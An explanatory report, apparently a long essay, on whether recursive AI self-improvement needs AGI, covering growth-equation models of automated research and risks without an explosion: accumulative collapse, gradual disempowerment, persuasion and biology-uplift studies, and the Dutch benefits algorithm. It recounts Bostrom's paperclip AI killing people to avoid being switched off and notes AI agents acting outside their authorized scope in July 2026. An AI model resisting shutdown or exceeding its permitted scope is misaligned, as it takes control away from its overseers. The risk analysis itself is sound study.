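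The best case for the opposite view comes from a startup founder in the same study, who pointed out that today's models are excellent at some things and poor at others. Such a system might improve itself quickly until it needed an ability it lacked, and then get stuck, while a system that was good at everything could keep improving in every respect. This is plausible, but to avoid getting stuck, a system would only need to be good at everything that AI research involves.

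Generality matters more under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human can. Important new ideas are rare, so there are few examples to learn from when trying to recognize one. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that AI models tend to learn what is typical of their data, while the most valuable research ideas are exceptions. People develop good research taste after working on perhaps a few dozen projects. A machine that needed thousands of examples might never acquire that taste without first becoming a much more efficient learner, which would make it more general in ARC Prize's sense.

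Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never acquired good research taste. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly make systems larger, see what breaks and fix it. If Claude does nearly all of that work, each person can direct much more research. But people then become the bottleneck. Anthropic says that human code review already is one, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.

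## The growth model: how much of AI research must be automated

As long as AI research depends partly on people, they limit how much AI can speed it up. If machines take over the rest of the work, progress might keep accelerating, or it might slow down again as discoveries become harder to make. Economists have a standard model of how growing research capacity and growing difficulty affect the rate of progress, and several have applied it to AI. The model's condition for an intelligence explosion does not include AGI.

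### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software. Most models of an explosion measure it by efficiency, so *A* doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work. Ord starts from a simple equation for a quantity whose growth depends on its own size:

rate of change of *A* = *k* × *A*^*p*

Here *k* is a constant, and *A*^*p* means *A* raised to the power *p*. The kind of growth depends on *p*. Suppose *A* has just doubled, so that the next doubling has to add twice as much as the last one did:

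- If *p* = 0, the rate hasn't changed, and the next doubling takes twice as long. Growth follows a straight line.
- If *p* = ½, the rate is 1.41 times as high, and the next doubling takes 1.41 times as long. This is faster than a straight line but slower than exponential.
- If *p* = 1, the rate has doubled as well, and the next doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
- If *p* = 2, the rate has quadrupled, and the next doubling takes half as long.

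Any *p* above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, the kind in Bostrom's curve, in which *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth can also fall between exponential and hyperbolic. If the rate of change were *A* × log *A*, *A* would eventually outgrow any exponential but remain finite at every date. Ord thinks this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of them grew.

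To see what *p* might be for AI research, Ord uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of change of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is each researcher's productivity. The exponent *λ* describes crowding. If *λ* is ½, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent *β* describes the growing scarcity of good ideas, which economists call fishing out and which Thorstad stresses.

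With a fixed number of researchers, *p* is 1 − *β*, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones suggested that human technology has done better than this because it also supported a growing population, and therefore more researchers. An AI workforce could grow much faster. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, *C*, times the efficiency of the software:

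*L* = *C* × *A*

Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that such a workforce might number 20 million researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that AI systems use on a research task of up to eight hours. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. If the software then became twice as efficient, the same chips could run 40 million.

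With labour growing in this way and computing power fixed, Jones's equation turns into the simple one, with

*p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

So growth is faster than exponential if *λ* is greater than *β*, because the extra researchers then speed up progress by more than the scarcity of ideas slows it down.

This is strictly an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because the number of researchers grows while each stays as clever as before. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. *L* counts only labour in AI research, which is the important point for the claim that the singularity depends on artificial general intelligence.

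### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues express the same condition as a ratio, which they call the returns to research effort:

*r* = *λ* / *β*

Progress accelerates while *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.5, for example, efficiency doubles one and a half times each time research effort doubles, which is more than enough to double the effort again.

Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the exponent written *p* above. Ord's *r* and the ratio *λ*/*β* both pass 1 when *λ* overtakes *β*, but they can differ elsewhere. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.3, Ord's *r* is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. The two are easy to confuse because they are almost equal when *β* is very close to 1, as it is in the estimates that Chan and colleagues use.

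Those estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of research effort with software progress in three subfields of AI. Their central values for *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares such estimates and attributes that interval to language models, which are the most relevant case. It also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

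The historical data may make *r* look too high. While researchers were improving the software, companies were also buying far more chips, and some improvements, such as the transformer, bring big gains in large training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the same research effort might achieve less. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make *r* look too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. The evidence favours a value above 1, but it is weak for such an important number.

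### The projected tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate once AI had taken over all AI research. Averaged over the three subfields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as it takes now from software improvements alone. After about eight and a half doublings, or 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today.

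The outcome is very sensitive to the difference between *λ* and *β*. The table shows how long efficiency would take to double ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase, if the first doubling took 4.5 months in every case.

| *λ* − *β* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 91 months |
| 0 | the same | 45 months |
| 0.39 | 24% shorter | 18 months |

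The calculation uses a *λ* of 1.40, which is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord and Tadepalli both limit *λ* to 1, because crowding can only reduce what each researcher adds. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.72, *r* hardly changes, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. This difference is modest, and the calculation is cautious in starting from today's pace, since replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of automated ones should already have raised it.

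The more serious doubts are about the other assumptions. The 17 months begin only once AI research is fully automated, which it isn't yet. The calculation also assumes that *r* stays constant and that shortages of computing power or data don't slow the research. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, so applying them to efficiency that doubles every few weeks is a big extrapolation.

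Taken literally, the equation also makes *A* infinite at about month 19, two months after the tenfold speed-up. Nobody expects that, partly because improving an AI system takes time.

### How long each round takes

The equations treat growth as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because a company has to design, train and test a new system before the system can do any research. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and argues that most models neglect it.

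Suppose the first round takes 6 months, the second 3, the third 1.5, and so on. The total is

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

After four rounds, 11.25 months have passed, and infinitely many more rounds fit into the three weeks or so before month 12. If each round raises *A* by the same amount, however small, *A* becomes infinite at that point. Ray Solomonoff described a similar series in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years and then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. Computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

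If every round takes six months, there are four rounds in two years and twenty in ten. Each round multiplies *A* by a finite number, so *A* is still finite at the end, though it may be enormous. For example, if *A* starts at 2 and each round squares it, it grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within two years. The doubling time shrinks towards zero in this example while the generation time stays the same, which is why Ord insists on measuring them separately.

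A vertical asymptote requires the rounds to shrink fast enough for their total time to stay finite. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting this condition. If the *n*th round takes 6/*n* months, the first five take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and later ones shrink towards zero, but their total eventually exceeds any number of months.

Real generation times can't shrink towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In their tenfold projection, the third doubling of efficiency takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. A company might keep up by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by finding ways to train models faster, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. Some hardware feedback loops are even slower. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced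 chip-printing method would take decades.

He instead expects, roughly, that progress will speed up as AI replaces slower human work, until the rounds are about as short as they can get. It would then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate and finally level off at some ceiling. This would rule out a mathematical singularity, but it could still be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. If rounds could get no shorter than a month and each doubled *A*, *A* would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

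### Computing power and data

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company has enough chips for ten large experiments a month, adding a million researchers may only lengthen the wait to run one. But the extra researchers might choose better experiments, or find a way to learn the same thing from small ones.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops them from adding anything. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over those years while researchers' wages rose, so the companies' changing mix of the two shows how easily one can replace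 the other.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted all computing power for research equally, *σ* was about 2.6, and extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. The other version assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so progress depends on how many nearly full-sized experiments a company can run. There *σ* was about zero, and extra researchers without extra experiments achieved nothing. An explosion would then happen only if new ideas became easier to find as research went on, so quickly that even a human staff of fixed size could set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

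The pessimistic result rests on the weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. In effect, they assumed the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

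Small experiments could remove the bottleneck, but only if AI kept getting better at predicting from them what will work in the largest models as those models grew. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage isn't enough, even if researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size and so run a thousand times as many.

Data might run short too. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own practice material, because a computer can check the answers. AI research shares some of this advantage, since a system can change a training program and test whether the result improves. In biology, a system may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. An explosion could therefore be much easier to sustain in AI research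 than in most other fields.

### The share of research that machines can do

The equations so far describe the case where machines do all the research. Generality enters the model as the share of AI research tasks that machines can do. Even machines that can do all of these tasks might fall short of AGI.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to this share. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and each step has to wait for the one before. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly, people still need 10 days for the rest, so the project can go at most 10 times as fast. If AI does 99 days' worth, the limit is 100 times. The last few per cent therefore affect the speed far more than the first 90, and a defender of the dependence claim can reasonably suspect that they include work requiring judgement that AI still lacks.

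The limits are higher if plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. A researcher who can run unlimited experiments, for example, doesn't have to choose them as carefully. Tadepalli takes 0.61 as his main value for how easily research tasks can replace one another, on a scale where zero means not at all. At zero, his model gives the same limits of 10 and 100. At 0.61, automating 90 per cent of tasks could speed up research by as much as 370 times if computing power were unlimited.

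The share also changes as AI improves. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. He estimates how fast it shrinks from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Each time the time horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. If people were doing 10 per cent of the work, they would do 4 per cent after one doubling and 1.6 per cent after two. Under the strictest assumption, the limit on the speed-up would rise from 10 times to 25 and then to about 60.

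But with a fixed number of chips, a company that automates more tasks has less computing power for each one, so AI also has to do each task more efficiently. In Tadepalli's terms, that includes doing it better at the same cost. An explosion therefore requires both capability (the share of tasks that AI can do) and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, similar to *r*, and both have to exceed 1.

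Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of draws. He warns that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges he chose and the data are poor.

Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of cases. If Tadepalli is right, the cost of work that AI can already do is a more likely obstacle to an explosion than AI's lack of breadth. This finding counts against the dependence claim, but it relies on a doubtful assumption. Tadepalli measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it. Choosing a research direction may take an experienced scientist an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming, in which case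 he has overestimated how fast the human share is shrinking. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It would count AI that chose research directions better than any human only as more efficient, so it can't capture an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

Even so, his approach avoids a strange consequence of the simpler equations, which treat researchers as interchangeable. Those equations imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is probably false, and it may also be false that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace him.

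### Temporary spurts and narrow explosions

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of a system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, shows how this could produce a spurt of growth that soon ends. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI keeps finding ways to make one of them cheaper. Once that process is nearly free, the total has fallen from $100 million to about $50 million, and further improvements to it make almost no difference. A spurt also ends if the part that AI is improving approaches a natural limit. For example, code that runs at half of the maximum possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

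The same economists consider an explosion confined to narrow capabilities, separating the abilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the first kind. AI could therefore become better and better at designing algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming in general, while improving much more slowly at nursing or negotiation.

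Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything very dramatic happening. Ord's example is a machine's average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes on the tasks being measured. Similarly, a system with an infinite METR time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work METR tests, but it might still be slow to learn or lack creativity.

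A narrow intelligence explosion wouldn't need AGI, but a system that is superhuman only at writing training programs might not end human control of the future. Like a specialist version of Good's machine, it would first have to build something more general than itself. This is little comfort, because a system that excels at AI research would be well suited to working out how to do that.

### How strong the loop is now

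Cunningham and his co-authors also estimate whether the loop could already sustain itself. They measure AI's capabilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and their calculation has three parts:

1. A 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
2. A 1 per cent increase in research effort has led to about a 1 per cent gain in efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year.
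3. So for the loop to sustain itself, an extra 0.065 points must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 1 per cent, which is about 15 per cent for each full point.

The economists estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that each point has added only about 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents. At that rate, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to another of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.35, then 0.2, and the gains shrink towards zero.

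The threshold is quite uncertain because it depends on the returns to research. The second step assumes returns of about 1, which is lower than Ho and Whitfill's estimates. With a return of 1.4, the threshold would fall to 11 per cent, and with 1.9 to about 8, so the loop would already be strong enough. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ho and Whitfill counted only labour as research effort. Other evidence suggests the threshold could be higher. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than the economists assumed, the return on it is lower and the threshold is higher.

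In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the estimates very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The productivity gain from each extra point has also been rising, so the loop may reach the threshold even if it was well below in September.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If an initial gain of 1 per cent leads to further gains of 0.6 per cent, 0.35 per cent and so on, the total is about 2.4 per cent. A loop that can't sustain itself could therefore still more than double the pace of progress, as long as companies keep adding researchers and chips.

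Ord points out that a loop can be weak now and strong later, or the reverse, so even precise measurements over a short period are only limited evidence of what it will do. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. Tadepalli would rather know how fast efficiency is improving, because in his model knowing that alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

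### AGI without an explosion

In the growth model, even full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee the intelligence explosion Good expected. Suppose *λ* is 0.8, *β* is 1, and a company builds an undisputed AGI. Progress might speed up briefly as millions of machines joined a few thousand human researchers. After that, unless the company bought more chips, each doubling of efficiency would take 15 per cent longer than the last, as in the first row of the table above.

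An AGI might also be too expensive to start an explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a machine to cost up to five times as much as the human it replaces. At that price, a company that spent its whole research budget on AGI would get a fifth as much labour as before. The company would do better to keep its human researchers until the machines became cheaper, and how soon that happened would depend partly on those researchers' work.

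If large experiments are the bottleneck, even an unlimited supply of excellent artificial researchers would have to wait for chips. More chips might come eventually, because better AI earns money that companies can spend on them. Cunningham and his co-authors include this loop in a larger version of their model, and it could in principle sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. But they expect this loop to work more slowly, since companies must first sell the AI and build the data centres.

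## Catastrophe and serious harm without an intelligence explosion

Without an intelligence explosion, people are much less likely to lose control of AI through a sudden jump in its abilities. But the reassurance claim is that there is no serious cause for concern without AGI, so defending it also means addressing two other concerns. One is a slower catastrophe, for example if years of cyberattacks and propaganda leave societies unable to survive a crisis. The other is serious harm that doesn't destroy civilization, such as a faulty computer program that ruins thousands of families.

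Neither concern requires an intelligence explosion, but some versions of the slow catastrophe do require very capable AI. Someone who doubts only the explosion therefore has more reason to worry about those versions than someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause this.

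A decisive risk involves a sudden event with a single cause, usually a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, and then use their bodies as raw material. Each computer and factory it seizes helps it seize more, and nothing is strong enough to stop it. An intelligence explosion is the best-known way for such a machine to arise before anyone is ready. Kasirzadeh notes that some researchers also fear a decisive event from AI that is extremely powerful in a few fields but not general.

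An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller disruptions. Each one weakens society a little, until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. No single AI system has to be very dangerous, because the disruptions reinforce one another.

Weakening several essential systems at once can make a country's collapse much more likely. Suppose a country has five essential systems, such as electricity and banking, and collapses only if at least three fail in the same year. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of collapse is about 0.9 per cent a year. If AI-related problems raise each system's chance of failing to 30 per cent, the chance of collapse rises to about 16 per cent, nineteen times as high.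 It is higher still if one failure makes another more likely, as when a power cut disrupts banking.

### Kasirzadeh's scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and agents manage much of daily life and even refrigerators exchange data. The first four developments below take place side by side over many years, and the last three follow quickly:

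1. Personalized propaganda and fake videos make rational public debate almost impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
3. Democracies and dictatorships alike adopt mass surveillance, and people begin to censor themselves.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
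5. A cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at the same time.
6. The blackouts crash financial markets and set off riots. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order, while errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks.
7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

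The scenario assumes AI well beyond today's in some respects, but no superintelligence and no machine that wants to harm humanity. No new jobs replace the lost ones because AI systems do even their own maintenance and creative development. This is a form of self-improvement, but it doesn't cause an intelligence explosion. Whether such systems would be AGIs depends on the definition. For the propaganda, surveillance and cyberattacks, far less advanced AI would be enough.

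The last step is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies were growing again within two years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

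She also concedes that researchers need simulations to test and refine her hypothesis, and she gives no probability for it. She allows for a more modest version in which the accumulated risks lead to a catastrophe that is not existential. This version is much easier to believe, and it is enough to cast doubt on the reassurance claim.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that might not include a single dramatic event. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

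1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but they don't do so automatically.
2. People keep them in line partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because all three depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose much of this influence.
4. Where harmful behaviour already pays, AI may pursue it more effectively than people do.
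5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry lobbies for weaker laws.
6. People could therefore end up unable to influence what happens to them, or even to feed themselves.

The second step is the most original. We notice elections and boycotts, but rarely how much being needed protects us. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue. A government that taxes wages has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive, while one that sells oil can ignore them. Revenue from taxing AI companies could have the same effect. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but he might not need them if machines could do their work.

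The same reasoning applies to the economy. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money and spend it. If AI did most of the work, people without other income would have little to spend, and companies would have less reason to serve them.

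Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever, perhaps because the government gives everyone an income, but they no longer decide much. In the absolute form, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Prosperity would not be a reliable sign of safety. In their simplified model, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

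People might see this coming and still fail to stop it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster competitor that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Some remedies create new problems, such as taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, which makes people more dependent on a state that needs them less. Making every AI obey its owner wouldn't be enough either, because the owners' own incentives drive the process.

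The danger is therefore hard to manage by testing AI models one at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the gradual loss of control as a separate pathway that is unintentional and has no single agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen after companies release their systems, such as making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

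Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI eventually outcompetes people in almost every role, from economic labour to companionship, but not that its abilities jump suddenly. A single machine that could fill all these roles would be an AGI by most definitions, though thousands of specialized systems might fill them together. Someone who thinks machines will never outcompete people this widely therefore has a good objection to the full scenario, but someone who only expects AI to improve slowly does not.

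Milder versions, in which a state could come to depend on its citizens less but not stop depending on them, need less capable AI. It is unclear how bad this would be. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a healthy democracy, so a government that needs its citizens' taxes less doesn't have to neglect them. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still relies on its people to staff its schools, businesses and army. There is no precedent for a state that needs its people for almost nothing.

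*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The criticism is fair, especially of Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a trade war and a series of financial crises could easily deprive AI companies of chips and money. But an interruption wouldn't necessarily undo the damage already done, such as a society's loss of trust in its institutions.

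### How well AI persuades people

Manipulation plays a part in both scenarios, and researchers can test it with today's models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI that argued for one side, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and earn cash prizes.

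The table shows how far each group moved opinion, in points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human groups. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters did not improve significantly and remained about 4 points behind the AI.

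AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed and volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

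In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, more than three times the roughly 7 pence that professional fundraisers achieved.

These results don't show that AI can control what people believe. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fourth, its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also volunteered for a paid study, and few voters will spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. A lasting effect would probably require repeated conversations. But millions of people do talk to chatbots repeatedly, and the companies that run these chatbots can decide which positions they argue for.

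The experiments used ordinary commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Landgrebe and Smith consider language models narrow, but say that only an AGI could persuade people well enough to bring about a singularity. If these models are narrow, then narrow AI can already out-argue world-champion debaters, at least in writing. This is well short of winning over a government, but the experiments are a far better test of AI persuasion than ELIZA.

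### Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

The evidence on biological weapons is much less alarming, at least for older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best language models of the time, with safety filters switched off.

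Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

The trial does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, which they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about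 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a considerable benefit.

The study is also limited evidence about the worst case. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so they may have made the work look too easy. But they tested novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of AI because she could recognize its mistakes. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable. The trial is a good reason to distrust claims that a high score on a biology test makes an AI dangerous in anyone's hands, but it isn't a reason to stop testing whether models are dangerous.

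### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Much simpler technology has already caused harm. The Dutch tax office used an algorithm to find parents cheating the childcare benefits system, and as a result it falsely accused thousands of fraud, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). Many had to repay large sums they did not owe. By February 2024 the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million in debts and arrears, most of it connected with the victims.

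Even a fairly accurate scoring system can flag mostly innocent people if fraud is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of 500,000 families cheat, and that a program catches 90 per cent of the cheats but also flags 5 per cent of the honest families. It flags 4,500 cheats and 24,750 honest families, so about 85 per cent of the families it flags are innocent. These aren't the Dutch figures, but they show why officials should treat a high score as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

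The algorithm was only part of the problem. Officials also demanded back a whole year's benefits over small mistakes, and the courts allowed this for years. A human fraud team with the same attitude would have done harm too, but a program can score every family in the country, and officials can easily assume that its scores are justified.

The Dutch government has told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that every parent it recognizes as a victim has received €30,000. Of these parents, 97 per cent have now had an individual assessment, after which the average award is about €40,400. In the Ministry of Finance's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026), a letter to the senate, the responsible minister calls what the government did to the victims "ongekend onrecht", or unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned over the scandal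 in January 2021, but the government hopes to finish compensating the parents by the end of 2027, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

Nobody would call the tax office's algorithm an AGI or expect it to improve itself. If the reassurance claim means that AI without general intelligence does no serious harm, the Dutch case refutes it. A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that such harms, however bad, are not catastrophes and that ordinary governments can deal with them.

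### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did, and remain under human control. They think people will therefore have time to adapt. They also discuss the dangers of accidents, arms races, misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, and they argue that the best protection against catastrophe is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

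Resilience protects against many threats. If an electricity company can restart its grid quickly after a cyberattack, it doesn't matter much whether the attacker used AI or which model. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes four groups of measures that Narayanan and Kapoor propose. One protects democratic institutions, another builds the technical and political skills needed for defence, a third is useful whatever happens to AI, and the last is based on the assumption that people stay in control.

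The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted companies or governments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone steals or copies the restricted model, the protection is gone, and a country that relied on the restriction may have neglected its other defences. In slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track", and warns that some defences against superintelligence would reduce resilience.

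This is a good answer to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which civilization collapses because it has become fragile. She recommends something similar, a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share warnings, as financial regulators do. Her main difference from Narayanan and Kapoor is that she also wants strict central oversight of the most advanced AI.

Resilience is a less convincing answer to gradual disempowerment. It depends on governments and companies that respond to people's needs, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions would lose their reasons to respond. A court or a parliament could survive every cyberattack and still stop serving the public. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that AI will spread slowly enough for people to notice and change the rules, but this works only if they are right about the speed.

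Critics think Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about that and much else. The AI Futures Project, which made the *AI 2027* forecast, rejects their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology doesn't become normal just because its effects are gradual at first. Human control also looks less secure than it did when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, because AI agents acted outside their authorized scope in July 2026. That failure counts against assuming that people will keep control without effort, though it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since normal technologies have accidents too.

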